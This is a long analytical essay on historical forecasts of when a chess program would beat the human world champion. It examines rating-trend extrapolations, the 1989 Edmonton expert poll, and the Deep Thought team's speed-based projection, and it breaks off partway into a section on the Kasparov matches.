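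A fairer comparison is the rating gain from the same increase in computation. Belle needed 5.5 times as much computation to search one ply deeper. The same increase lets a modern engine, with a branching factor between 1.5 and 2, search about 2.5 to 4.2 plies deeper, which adds 123 to 210 points at Hyatt's figure. That is between half and five-sixths of Belle's 246 points, and some of the remaining gap is due to draws and to the much higher level of play.

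The same problem affects the self-play experiments. Heinz distinguishes a true fixed depth, where every line has the same length, from a fixed *iteration* depth, where the program stops after a set round of search but still prunes and extends lines. The Turk used extensions. Fritz 6 ran with its selective search on, so its average of 126 points per ply isn't directly comparable with Belle's 217, although the decline from one Fritz match to the next is still informative. Diogo Ferreira's later experiment with the engine Houdini had 24,000 games, more than Heinz's, but Houdini also searched selectively, so its value per ply belongs with the modern figures.

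Confusing plies with doublings causes a larger error. An estimate of 50 to 70 points per ply is attributed to Levy and Newborn, whose book *How Computers Play Chess* appeared in 1991. It was probably meant as a value per doubling of speed. Hyatt gives the same range for a doubling of thinking time, and the self-play experiments published by 1991 all showed gains of 195 points or more per ply. A gain of 50 to 70 points per doubling corresponds to 123 to 172 points per full-width ply, a cautious but reasonable figure for the time. A 2200 machine would then need about 400 to 4,000 times its speed to reach 2800. If the range applied to each full-width ply instead, the machine would need at least two million times its speed.

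## Dates for a computer champion from rating trends and from polled experts

The simplest way to date a computer champion is to plot the best program's rating for each year, draw a straight line through the points and read off the year when the line reaches the champion's rating. If the best program has rating R₀ in year t₀ and gains m points a year, it catches a champion with rating C in the year

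t = t₀ + (C − R₀) / m

The slope m in this formula combines everything that makes programs stronger, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how many rating points an extra ply or a doubling of speed adds. At Newborn's 100 points per doubling, hardware that doubles in speed every two years contributes 50 points a year, and better programming accounts for the rest. But the method assumes that hardware and programming together will keep adding the same number of points each year.

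### Levy's line to 1994

The best-known extrapolation, David Levy's *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), extended the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. The source for that date is *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a Usenet thread in which Jay Whitley summarized Levy and Newborn's 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*.

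Extrapolating the ratings in Levy's 1984 article gives much the same year. The best programs rose from just above 1600 in 1974 to Belle's 2203 in September 1983, or about 65 points a year. Kasparov's record rating was roughly 2900 on the American scale, 697 points above Belle's. At that rate, a program would match it 10.7 years later, in the spring of 1994.

The agreement is partly luck, because it depends on starting the line in 1974. Levy's graph began in 1967 with Mac Hack, which Hsu and colleagues call the first program to reach the standard of an average tournament player. That standard is a rating of about 1500. A line from 1500 in 1967 to Belle's 2203 rises only 42 points a year and doesn't reach 2900 until 2000, six years later than the line from 1974.

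A line that starts at 1500 in 1967 and reaches even 2800 by 1994 has to pass 2370 in 1985. No machine had an official rating that high then. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess* reported in November 1985 that Hitech had just become a master, with the highest rating any machine had achieved. Levy probably had higher figures for the latest programs, since performance ratings run ahead of official ones while a program is improving. A fitted line can also pass below its earliest points, which would make it steeper.

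### How far the date moves

The table starts from Belle's 2203 in September 1983 and shows the year in which the line reaches the champion for different slopes.

| Points gained per year | Champion at 2800 | Champion at 2900 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1998 | 2001 |
| 50 | 1995 | 1997 |
| 65 | 1992 | 1994 |
| 80 | 1991 | 1992 |

Adding 100 points to the champion's rating delays the date by 100/m years, where m is the computers' yearly gain in rating points. The delay is a year and a half at 65 points a year and two and a half years at 40. Forgetting to convert Kasparov's international rating to the American scale would cause an error of about this size. The yearly gain matters more, because the record plausibly supports any value from 40 to 80 points, and the date moves by seven to nine years across that range.

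Chance in the games alone leaves the date uncertain by several years. If the 1974 and 1983 ratings each had a standard error of 57 points, as performance ratings over 25 games do, the rating projected for 1994 would have a standard error of about 140 points, because the projection extends 11 years beyond data that span only nine. At 65 points a year, that is a standard error of about two years in the date, which gives a 95% range from 1990 to 1998. More data points would narrow this range, but they wouldn't correct the error if ratings didn't rise in a straight line.

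Choosing the top-rated program each year also biases the forecast. When several programs have uncertain ratings, the highest-rated one probably owes part of its rating to luck. If the effect of luck is similar every year, it raises the whole trend line without changing its slope, and the forecast date comes out a little too early.

### Two more dates, 1997 and 2000

In an article written around the end of 1993, L. Stephen Coles fitted one line to the ratings of chess programs and another to those of the best human players. Dr. Dobb's' *Computer Chess* gives his slopes as 40 points a year for programs and two for humans. The lines cross in 1997 at a rating of about 2820, and Coles allowed a tolerance of ten points. That tolerance, equal to three months of progress for programs at his rate, is far too small for data of this kind.

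Coles's line was also above the actual rating of the latest machine. A program that gains 40 points a year and reaches 2820 in 1997 should have been at 2660 in 1993, but Coles gave the latest version of Deep Thought only "2,550-plus". If the forecast starts from that rating, the program is about 260 points behind the human champion and gains on him by 38 points a year, so it catches up in about 2000. Fitting a line to the whole record and starting from the latest machine are both reasonable methods, but their dates differ by three years.

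Coles had read that an extra ply was worth as much as 250 points at lower levels but only about 100 above 2200, so he thought the curve might flatten before it reached the champion's rating. If speed and programming had improved at a constant rate, such a drop would have cut the yearly gain by more than half once Belle passed 2200 in 1983. No such fall is visible by 1990, when Deep Thought was rated 2552, a gain of about 50 points a year since Belle. Either the value of a ply hadn't dropped so far, or special-purpose chips had made up for it. In the end, Coles thought that IBM's planned machine with 1,000 parallel processors might bring the date forward from his trend line's prediction to 1994.

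*The Age of Intelligent Machines*, a 1990 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, includes a chronology that lists "The world chess champion is a computer" under the year 2000, without a derivation. Elsewhere in the chronology, Kurzweil wrote that computing power per unit of cost had doubled every 18 to 24 months for forty years. At Newborn's 100 points per doubling, that would add 50 to 67 points a year and take a program from 2552 in 1990 to 2900 in five to seven years. Kurzweil's date was therefore later than his own hardware figure would have suggested.

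### Whether yearly progress was steady

A chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) shows computer ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 47 points a year if Deep Blue's entry is 2725. Over the same period, by Moravec's count, the number of move sequences that machines could examine grew ten-millionfold, or by 23 doublings. Ratings therefore rose by an average of about 83 points per doubling, close to the 79 to 100 points that Belle, Hitech and Lotech imply. But the 83 points include programmers' contributions, which Moravec also thought important, so speed alone must have contributed less.

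*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no sources for Moravec's ratings or for Coles's, so the chart's steady trend is hard to check. The rating of 800 for the 1950s is especially doubtful, because hardly any program could play a whole game then, let alone enter tournaments. A better test of the trend is to draw a straight line between Moravec's end points and compare it with ratings from other sources.

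| Year | Best program | Rating | Moravec's end points joined by a line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | about 1500 | 1320 | +180 |
| 1974 | Strongest programs | just above 1600 | 1650 | −50 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 | 2100 | +100 |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 | 2300 | +100 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 2420 | +130 |

The ratings stay within 200 points of the trend line, or about four years of progress. That is fairly steady over 23 years, but it would have been little help to forecasters at the time, who could see only the recent part of the record. Between 1967 and 1974 the best rating rose by only about 14 points a year, and at that pace a program would have reached the champion's level in about 2065. In 1984, extrapolating the gain since 1974 would have given a date of 1994. Levy predicted in 1973 that no program would reach International Master level before the end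 of the century, which was a fair reading of the previous seven years.

Computer ratings appear to have risen more slowly between 1990 and 1997, but this may reflect a change of rating pool. From Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990 to Moravec's figure of 2700–2750 for Deep Blue in 1997, the gain was only 21 to 28 points a year, about half the earlier average. However, Deep Thought's rating was American, and Moravec may have meant Deep Blue's as an international one. If so, subtracting from Deep Thought's rating the 150 points by which Levy thought American ratings were higher raises the gain to between 43 and 50 points a year, close to the earlier average.

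The Swedish list is a much better series because it is based on thousands of games, although AI Impacts took the figures from Wikipedia without verifying them. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress and found none, but this is a weak test of whether progress was steady. At around 50 points a year, a ten-year jump means 500 points at once, and the yearly gain could double or halve over a decade without producing one.

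The average slope is stronger evidence. The top Swedish rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year, the same as on Moravec's chart for the four decades before 1997. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, likewise puts the historical rate at about 50 points a year. Programs therefore improved by an average of 40 to 50 points a year from beginner level to far beyond any human player. That rate can't continue forever. The Princeton post cites Regan's work for an estimate that perfect play would be rated about 3600.

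The list is less useful for dating a champion because it covers programs on ordinary computers and forms its own rating pool. Its top rating did not pass Kasparov's peak of 2851 until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. That was nine years after Deep Blue won the match with special hardware.

Whether a trend is a straight line also depends on the scale. Princeton CITP points out that anyone can straighten an exponential curve by taking logarithms, and defends the Elo scale as the one chess players chose long before the debate about AI. Changing the scale can change a forecast greatly. If a forecaster replaces each rating R with 10^(R/400), a scale on which two players' expected scores are in the same ratio as their numbers, a straight line through the 1974 and 1983 ratings reaches the equivalent of 2900 in about the year 2500. The rating formula does not make the gain in Elo points per year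 constant, so forecasters had to rely on the record, and on the observation that speed grew exponentially while strength grew roughly with the logarithm of speed.

### The Edmonton poll

The world computer chess championship took place in Edmonton, Canada, in late May 1989, and Deep Thought won all five of its games. Levy and Newborn's book reports that 43 of the computer scientists and strong players who attended estimated the year in which a program "will be able to defeat the human World Champion".

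Whitley gives the mean of the finite answers as 2005 and estimates the median as 2000. He also lists five individual answers. Hsu, who had designed Deep Thought's chip, said 1994. Larry Kaufman, an international master who wrote about chess computers, said 1995. Robert Hyatt said 2000, Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said never.

The mean has to leave out anyone who answered "never", so it makes the group look more optimistic than it was. The median can include those people by counting "never" as later than any year, though Whitley doesn't say whether he did this. The mean is also five years later than the median, which indicates that some answers were far in the future. The median, 2000, is the better figure for a typical opinion.

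Half the respondents expected a later date than the trend implied. Deep Thought was about 350 points below Kasparov's record rating. It would have closed that gap in 1994 if it gained 65 points a year, or in 1998 if it gained 40. The respondents almost certainly knew how strong Deep Thought was, since they had just watched it win every game and it had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen six months earlier. Many of them must have expected progress to slow down, or thought that beating the champion would take more than an equal rating.

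They may also have answered different questions. In the 1993 thread, Don Wedding asked whether "defeat" meant one game or a match, and gave 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Roy Eassa gave 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin also said 1996 for a game, but he thought a computer would never win a match, because a champion who could see the machines improving would have no reason to accept one. Whitley had copied the question exactly from the book and took it to mean a match. Hyatt, who had answered it in Edmonton, confirmed that people there were discussing when a computer could become champion, if the rules allowed it.

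A program rated far below the champion is much more likely to win a single game during a match than to win the match. A program 300 points behind should score about 15%, for instance by winning 10% of the games and drawing another 10%. It would then have a 47% chance of winning at least one game out of six, but only a 0.6% chance of winning the match. Even a program with the same rating as the champion would win fewer than half of its matches, since some would be tied. A match therefore becomes even in the year the two rating lines cross, though a lucky program could win earlier.

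### Levy's answer and Hyatt's revision

Levy's predicted date of 2014 for a computer champion was twenty years later than the date on his graph. New ratings can't explain the change, because programs had stayed fairly close to his trend line. Starting from Belle's rating, a program gaining 65 points a year would have reached about 2645 in mid-1990. Deep Thought's official rating was then 2552, but it had performed above 2600 since August 1988.

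He may never have believed that a computer would become champion in 1994. Extending a trend line shows what will happen if the trend continues, and someone can publish the result without expecting it to come true. He also had reason to think that ratings overstated programs' strength, since he had spent ten years beating them by keeping the position quiet. Programs earned their ratings against players who mostly didn't do this. The human champion could prepare for one opponent, and might keep winning long after a program matched his rating.

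A game from about the end of 1988 supported that view. Keene (1989), in the chess column *Computer slayer*, quotes Donald Michie's account of it. The journalist Dominic Lawson, a former county player with a strength of about 2250, played Deep Thought after about an hour of advice from Levy. Michie judged that Lawson's do-nothing play put the machine in extreme danger before he ran short of time and lost the 30-minute game. One fast game proves little, especially one that the machine won, but it was reasonable to wonder how Kasparov would do after a month of similar coaching.

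The 1989 workshop in Edmonton led to a book of papers, *Computers, Chess, and Cognition*, published in 1990. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a chapter in it by Levy called "How Will Chess Programs Beat Kasparov?" His 1986 title had begun with "When" instead of "How". Deep Thought had beaten Levy 4–0 before the book appeared, as he had predicted. He evidently didn't expect quiet play to save him, so his late date for a computer champion must have depended on how much better the champion could play quietly than he could.

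Hyatt also became more pessimistic. When Whitley asked him in March 1993 whether he had changed his mind about 2000, he answered that a computer might become champion between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on one evaluation problem, the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn in its way and no friendly pawn beside it. Such a pawn wins some games, but in others the opponent surrounds and captures it.

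To tell the two cases apart by search, a program would have to create the pawn, let both sides move their pieces to the best squares, and then see whether the pawn survived. That takes many more plies than any program could search, so the evaluation function has to distinguish the cases, and Hyatt didn't know how to make it do so. In a tournament two weeks earlier, his program had created such a pawn in a good position and scored the position highly, but then had so much trouble defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank because of a bonus meant to reward attacking pawns there, even though the rank had no pawns.

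Hyatt thought that search was already deep enough, and that programs would beat the champion only when their chess knowledge improved. He doubted that Deep Blue would reach its planned 14 plies, and expected Kasparov to survive the tactics even if it did. Hyatt knew more than almost anyone about how programs went wrong, and the weakness he described was real, but he didn't show that it would stop their ratings from rising. Those ratings had risen by 40 to 65 points a year for two decades without programs solving problems of this kind.

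His own estimate of the gap suggests an earlier date. Two days after his first reply, he wrote that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best machines. Programs gaining 40 to 65 points a year would close that gap between 1996 and 2000. They would have had to slow to at most 18 points a year to take until 2010, and to at most 11 to take until 2020. Hyatt had already expected them to catch up by about 2000 at a time when they were further behind.

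### Statements from 1988 to 1990

People who spoke to the press in these years were usually more definite than the poll. At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, Kasparov answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he offered his advice to any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Larsen at a tournament in Long Beach, California.

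Kasparov later raised his estimate of how strong a player computers could beat. A digest of old Usenet posts in Chess for All Ages (2015) records a visit to Harvard in November 1989, where he said that computers weren't yet a threat to the champion and that he would find a way to deal with them when they were. In a private message that Hsu and colleagues quoted in 1990, he accepted that a machine examining a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Less than three years earlier, he had exempted every grandmaster. He still relied on a belief that the best players could prepare for a machine's weaknesses, and had no rate of progress in mind.

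At the other extreme, Hans Berliner confidently predicted that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years, according to *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, Rocks's February 1989 column in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. A month later Keene gave the figure as four years. Neither columnist explained how Berliner had arrived at his estimate, and Rocks wrongly described him as the head of the Deep Thought project. To gain 350 points in three or four years, a program would have had to improve by 88 to 117 points a year, about twice the long-run average. That pace made sense only if the next machine was suddenly much faster. The Deep Thought team was planning such a machine, and in 1990 its members put the date as early as 1992.

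Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, which held the annual North American computer chess championship, also expected a computer champion within four years, according to Compute! (1990). Rocks was sceptical of such dates, writing that the programmers' past predictions had been "wildly optimistic", but he added that every chess writer who had said "never" had spoken too soon.

In 1985 Steven Edwards, who worked for the computer company Bull, bet $50 that a program would reach a USCF rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. This required a gain of only 27 points a year from Belle's rating of 2203, and Edwards won when Hitech reached 2400 well before the deadline. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion status, by rating or in a match, before the end of 1995. He lost that bet, which required a gain of about 64 points a year from Deep Thought's 1990 rating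 of 2552.

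## Forecasts from search depth and speed: Belle to Deep Thought

A trend line through past ratings gives a date but doesn't describe the machine that will win. Another way to forecast is to start from a machine that somebody plans to build and calculate how much stronger it should be than an existing one. If the existing machine has rating R₀ and searches s₀ positions per second, a planned machine that searches s₁ should have the rating

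R₁ = R₀ + p × log₂(s₁ / s₀)

where p is the number of rating points per doubling of speed. The same calculation works with depth, using points per ply and the number of extra plies. The forecast date is the date when the builders expect to finish, so it depends on their schedule and not on how fast programs improved in the past.

### Thompson's 12 or 13 plies

In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Ken Thompson recalled calculating in the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class. It might not win the title, but it would be comparable with the players who competed for it. He called the calculation "really fake-y" and didn't explain the steps.

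He guessed 2300 for Belle at eight plies, so reaching 2800 or 2900 with four or five more plies would mean gaining roughly 100 to 150 points per ply. He and Condon had expected much more, 250 points per ply, and at that rate a search of little more than ten plies would have been enough. He had either allowed for diminishing returns or left himself a wide margin.

Belle searched 160,000 positions per second. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching four plies deeper would take about 150 million positions per second, and five plies deeper about 800 million. Thompson recalled the estimate eight years after Deep Blue's win, when he could have known how deep Deep Blue searched, so his recollection is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast published at the time.

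### Deep Thought as the starting point

By 1990 Deep Thought had replaced Belle as the machine to extrapolate from. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that one of the original goals of Deep Thought's chief designer was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions per second, less than five times Belle's speed.

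The machine played its first game in May 1988. At Long Beach that November, it beat Larsen, a former contender for the world title, won five other games, drew one and lost one. It tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles, who took the whole $10,000 first prize because machines couldn't win money.

The team could choose between three ratings as a baseline: the official 2552, the performance rating above 2600 since August 1988, and the performance rating above 2650 that Hsu gives for 25 consecutive games in 1988. The 25-game result won the team a prize for the first machine to play at grandmaster level, but its rating is probably too high, because a team that can claim a prize after any run of 25 games will tend to claim it after a lucky one.

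Deep Thought also played the two best players in the world. In October 1989 an experimental version with six processors, searching more than two million positions per second, lost both games of an exhibition match to Kasparov. At 80 points per doubling, the extra speed should have raised its rating to about 2700. A 2700 machine would be expected to score only 24% against a champion rated 2900, so the result is no evidence that it was weaker than its speed implied. Hsu and colleagues weren't surprised by the loss but found the machine's play disappointing.

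In February 1990 Deep Thought played Anatoly Karpov, the former champion, and blundered in a drawn position after about 50 good moves. The team had gone back to two processors for this game because of software faults in the four- and six-processor versions. They believed a stable six-processor machine would have searched deep enough to avoid the blunder.

### The projection of 3400

By November 1989, an IBM representative had announced the next machine. According to a newsgroup post in Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015), it would search a billion moves per second and challenge Kasparov. In *Scientific American* in October 1990, Hsu and colleagues explained how they planned to reach that speed and how strong they thought the machine might be.

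Hsu was designing a new chip that would search at least three million moves per second, four times as many as Deep Thought. The machine would combine 1,000 of these chips, and the team expected it to be at least 300 times as fast as a single chip, which allowed for losing about 70% of the combined speed to idle or duplicated work. Together, the two gains would multiply Deep Thought's speed of 750,000 positions per second by 1,200, giving 900 million, close to the headline figure of a billion.

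The team expected such a machine to search 14 or 15 plies in most positions, and 30 to 60 plies in lines of forced replies. They estimated its rating at 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. They therefore started from Deep Thought's performance rating of about 2600, not its official rating of 2552.

They didn't state how many points they had assumed for each doubling of speed, but it is easy to recover. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, and 800 points over ten doublings is 80 points per doubling. The article's other figures give the same answer by a different route. An extra ply multiplied the number of positions by six and added about 200 points, so a doubling was worth

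200 / log₂ 6 = 200 / 2.58 = 77 points

Going from 750,000 positions per second to a billion multiplies the speed by 1,333, or 6^4.02. At one extra ply for each sixfold increase in speed, that adds four plies, or 800 rating points.

This coefficient was fairly cautious, below both Newborn's 100 and the 84 that Belle's round robin gives with the same branching factor. The forecast is as high as 3400 because the planned machine was ten doublings faster, and applying the coefficient to all ten at once was the bold step.

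By Thompson's estimate, the same machine would be rated 2800 or 2900, enough to contend for the world title. Belle searched eight plies at 160,000 positions per second, so a machine searching a billion positions per second could reach about 13. Hsu's team predicted a rating at least 500 points higher, mainly because they expected each extra ply to add as many points as the one before.

### Why the team promised less than 3400

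A 3400 player should score 95% against a 2900 champion, so the projection implied that the machine would beat Kasparov easily. The team was more cautious, writing that speed alone would let the machine "mount a serious challenge". They believed that many other planned improvements would then enable it to win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for the magazine's French edition, called this a logical mistake. *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (Alliot, 1990), a newsgroup post, translates his commentary into English. Nolot compared 3400 with a rating of 2800 for Kasparov and calculated that the machine would score about 24 points in a 25-game match. The rating formula gives the same result. He argued that if the team believed their figure, they should have written that the machine would destroy the champion.

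Hsu answered two days later that the 3400 came from "simple minded extrapolation", and that the English version made the team's reservations fairly obvious. The article did include the condition "If the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds", though a reader could easily miss how much depended on it. But the gap between the calculated rating and the promised result shows that the team didn't take 3400 literally.

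They didn't need to, because a much smaller gain of 30 points per doubling would have been enough. The machine started about 300 points behind Kasparov's record rating and had ten doublings to catch up. The table shows how the forecast changes with the points gained per doubling, starting from 2600 at 750,000 positions per second.

| Points per doubling | Rating after ten doublings | Expected score against a 2900 champion | Positions per second needed to reach 2900 |
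|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2900 | 50% | 770 million |
| 50 | 3100 | 76% | 48 million |
| 80 | 3400 | 95% | 10 million |
| 100 | 3600 | 98% | 6 million |

Even with steeply diminishing returns, the machine would have been rated above the champion. If the first of the four extra plies added 200 points and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would be 375 points, for a rating of 2975. The claim that a machine this fast would match the champion's rating was therefore much safer than the specific forecast of 3400.

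The last column implies that, if the team's coefficient was right, a machine searching ten million positions per second would already have equalled Kasparov. About a dozen of the new chips would reach that speed at the efficiency the team expected. The other 988 would be needed only if the coefficient was lower or Kasparov played better than his rating.

### Whether a ply would keep its value

The projection assumed that each additional ply would add the same number of rating points for four plies beyond the search depth of the fastest machine with an established rating. Belle's matches had gone no deeper than nine plies, and the planned machine was meant to search 14 or 15.

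Before either Deep Blue match, the Deep Thought team's Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) wrote in *Deep Blue System Overview* that Belle's gains had tapered off seriously beyond eight plies, but that this hadn't happened with faster machines. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that each extra ply kept adding as many rating points. Deep Thought ran 4.7 times as fast as Belle, or 2.2 doublings, and its rating was 350 to 400 points higher. At 80 points per doubling, speed accounts for only about 180 of those points. The rest must have come from something else, or the baseline ratings were wrong. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane suggested several explanations: Belle's design might not have suited higher speeds, the newer programs searched more selectively, and deep searchers might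 need different chess knowledge. If changes like these can add 200 points, they can also hide a decline in the rating gain from each extra ply.

The paper makes one much cleaner comparison, using the same program on two machines. Chess 4.5 played more than a full rating class (200 points) better on a Cyber 176 supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. The difference therefore comes from speed, and is at least 60 points per doubling. These ratings were on the USCF scale, so unlike Belle's they presumably reflect games against people. But Chess 4.5 was an amateur-level program, rated more than 500 points below Deep Thought.

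Hans Berliner thought speed was getting too much credit. In May 1990, Berliner (1990) announced in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall* that Hitech had won a tournament in the Netherlands against fourteen people and thirteen other computers. Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 with no increase in speed, as he gradually taught it patterns that matter in chess. Hsu replied that speed alone would predict a rating of roughly 2413, and that Deep Thought might be rated only 2400 if it ran as slowly as Hitech.

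Hsu's arithmetic works, because Deep Thought searched about six times as many positions as Hitech, which is worth one ply or 200 points, and 2600 minus 200 is 2400. But programs of equal speed could differ by hundreds of points. A forecast based on speed alone would have given Hitech the same 2413 rating in 1985 as in 1990, when in fact it was 263 points weaker in 1985. At 80 points per doubling of speed, that difference is worth more than three doublings. Hsu also estimated that the best commercial programs were 300 points stronger than the academic machines would have been at the same speed.

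This weakens the evidence for the slope of the line, because comparisons between machines can't measure it precisely when chess knowledge matters this much. The projection could still hold, since it depends only on the slope for one improving machine, not on every program falling on the same line.

Noam Elkies, a Harvard mathematician, questioned the extrapolation in the same discussion. He asked how strong the commercial programs would be at the academics' speeds, or with the thousandfold speedup that IBM planned. He presumed that their 300-point advantage would shrink, because otherwise they would be rated around 3000 at the academics' speeds, and IBM's planned speed would add another 800 points, for a rating of 3800. Elkies considered that result absurd and inferred that the rating gains from speed must shrink at some point. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show at what point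 they shrink.

Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine, later provided a small test of the coefficient. The IBM team completed it in 1991 and kept improving it, and it searched three to five million positions per second with 14 processors. By 1995 its builders put it about 200 points below Kasparov, compared with 350 for the original Deep Thought. That is a gain of 150 points over 2.1 to 2.8 doublings of search speed, or 53 to 71 points per doubling, even though the new machine also had more chess knowledge and completely new software.

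The ratings are too rough to rule out 80 points per doubling, but they don't support a higher figure. At the same pace, ten doublings from the original Deep Thought would have added 530 to 710 points, well over 300.

### Hardware by 1992

The forecast's date was precise mostly because it was based on the team's construction plan. If computer speed doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or twenty years, so it would have come in about 2010. The team proposed to achieve it in two years, with two of the doublings coming from the new chip and about eight from running 1,000 chips together.

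The schedule was more reckless than Hsu's earlier work made it look. Hsu had designed his first chess chip in six months and received working copies four months later. He and Thomas Anantharaman then entered a machine in the 1986 North American championship after only seven weeks of joint preparation. But that first chip had about 36,000 transistors and did little more than generate moves. The new one had to contain a complete chess machine, including a sophisticated evaluation function, and ended up with over a million transistors. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane report that designing it took more than three years.

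Using 1,000 chips at once was a separate problem. Chips searching in parallel often examine positions that a single chip would have used earlier results to skip. Alliot, a French computer scientist, asked in the same post whether speed would increase in proportion to the number of processors, or whether communication between them would eventually slow the machine down. Hsu's reply didn't address this. The team had just had to abandon its four- and six-processor versions for the Karpov game, so it had little practical evidence about 1,000.

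Errors in estimated speed change the predicted rating surprisingly little. If only 10% of the chips' combined speed had been useful instead of 30%, the machine would have lost 1.6 doublings, or about 130 points, lowering the projection to 3270. A delay in the chip, however, delays the machine by the same amount of time. The schedule was too ambitious for a team of three, as Chabris wrote in *The Last Human Champion?* (1996), and IBM's machine didn't beat Kasparov until five years after the earliest date in the forecast.

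Despite the delay, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane still planned in 1995 to build a machine with 1,024 chips and an effective speed of about a billion positions per second. They also thought that a single card with eight of the new chips might play at Kasparov's level if he came unprepared.

### Kasparov's objection

Kasparov's main objection, in his private message to the team, was that the very best players could prepare to exploit the special weaknesses of machines, and that human creativity and imagination, his own in particular, must triumph over "mere silicon and wire".

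Before the 1989 exhibition match, Kasparov called the computer "too simple, too straight, too primitive", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beating the Computer at CHESS*, and said that someone who knew a computer well could anticipate its moves. In the match he avoided his famous daring attacks and manoeuvred quietly, setting traps beyond the machine's search. Berliner commented that Kasparov had created positions that forced it to do the wrong things. Afterwards Kasparov said he didn't think any computer would beat the world's best player before the end of the century, a more cautious forecast than the "never" he gave a French magazine the same year.

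Ratings don't measure how well a machine plays against an opponent who has studied it for months. Hsu later cited Levy's 4–0 win over Cray Blitz in 1984 as an example, describing the two as comparable in strength. But Levy's American rating when he retired was about 300 points higher than the program's, and a player with that lead has roughly an even chance of winning 4–0. His special preparation probably helped, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much.

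Nolot also argued that tactics decided games between weaker players but that strategy mattered much more at the top, where Deep Thought was "a naught" and would probably remain one in 1992. Alliot agreed that chess couldn't be reduced to tactics, but concluded that a champion would have to play well strategically and make no tactical mistakes to beat the machine, because it would exploit the first one. Few games meet that standard, even in world championships.

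By Alliot's argument, faster search could answer part of Kasparov's objection without giving the machine any new understanding. A trap that lies eleven plies ahead stops working against a machine that searches fourteen. As the search gets deeper, the champion has to find plans whose point lies further ahead, while still avoiding every short-term error. Deeper search wouldn't remove weaknesses that last for the whole game, such as misjudging which pawn structures are good.

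In the article, Hsu and colleagues replied politely to Kasparov but didn't address preparation. They wrote that they respected his opinion, and that a match would set the ingenuity of one supremely talented individual against the work of generations of mathematicians, scientists and engineers. They thought the result would show whether collective effort could outshine the best achievements of the ablest people, not whether machines can think. Their reply gave no reason to expect the machine to win.

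Five years later the team quantified the objection. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane noted that Kasparov had studied all of Deep Thought's games before the 1989 match, and they guessed that this could have been worth another 200 points to him. Added to the rating gap of about 350, that left Deep Thought 550 points behind. They equated this deficit with three more plies of search. At a factor of six per ply, a machine equal to a prepared Kasparov would have to be 216 times as fast, searching at least 150 million positions per second instead of Deep Thought's 700,000.

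They had rounded up, since 550 points at 200 points per ply is 2.75 plies, which requires about 97 million positions per second. They also gave no derivation for the 200 points. Every extra 100 points of preparation would multiply the required speed by about 2.4. Still, this was a better forecast than the 1990 one, because it set a speed at which the match should be even and included the champion's main advantage.

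In the revised figures, two moderate errors together could also have cancelled the machine's lead. At 80 points per doubling, a billion positions per second put it 500 points ahead of Kasparov's record, or 300 after subtracting 200 for his preparation. At 50 points per doubling, it would have been only 200 points ahead, and the same subtraction would have made the match even.

After the 1997 match, Hsu charted the whole projection in the slides for *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, a talk about Deep Blue's chip. The chart plots FIDE rating against "normalized search depth", from Belle at four to eight plies through Hitech, Deep Thought and a Deep Blue prototype to a "target zone" for Deep Blue. Because he published it after the result was known, it illustrates the team's reasoning but isn't an independent forecast.

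The chart leaves out Belle's nine-ply version, the only one that searched deeper than the point where Hsu thought Belle's gains had tapered off. Where the shallower versions fall on the FIDE scale depends on whatever conversion he used. On a later slide, Hsu warned that "Speed alone might not be enough". He wrote that Deep Thought had been a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, because people in a serious match learn from a computer's mistakes and exploit its weaknesses.

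## The 1997 result compared with the forecasts

Kasparov played three matches against machines built by Hsu and his colleagues. He beat Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989 and Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, then lost 3½–2½ to a rebuilt Deep Blue in May 1997. The forecasts can be checked against the date of that loss, and the scores give a rough measure of how much strength the extra speed added.

### Kasparov's wins in 1989 and 1996

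Kasparov won the first game of their 1989 match in 52 moves and the second in 37. "I expected it", he said after the first game, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer--Twice*. Campbell suspected a bug, because the machine "wasn't looking at the right moves". The rating gap alone can explain the result, since a player with an expected score of 24% loses both games about half the time.

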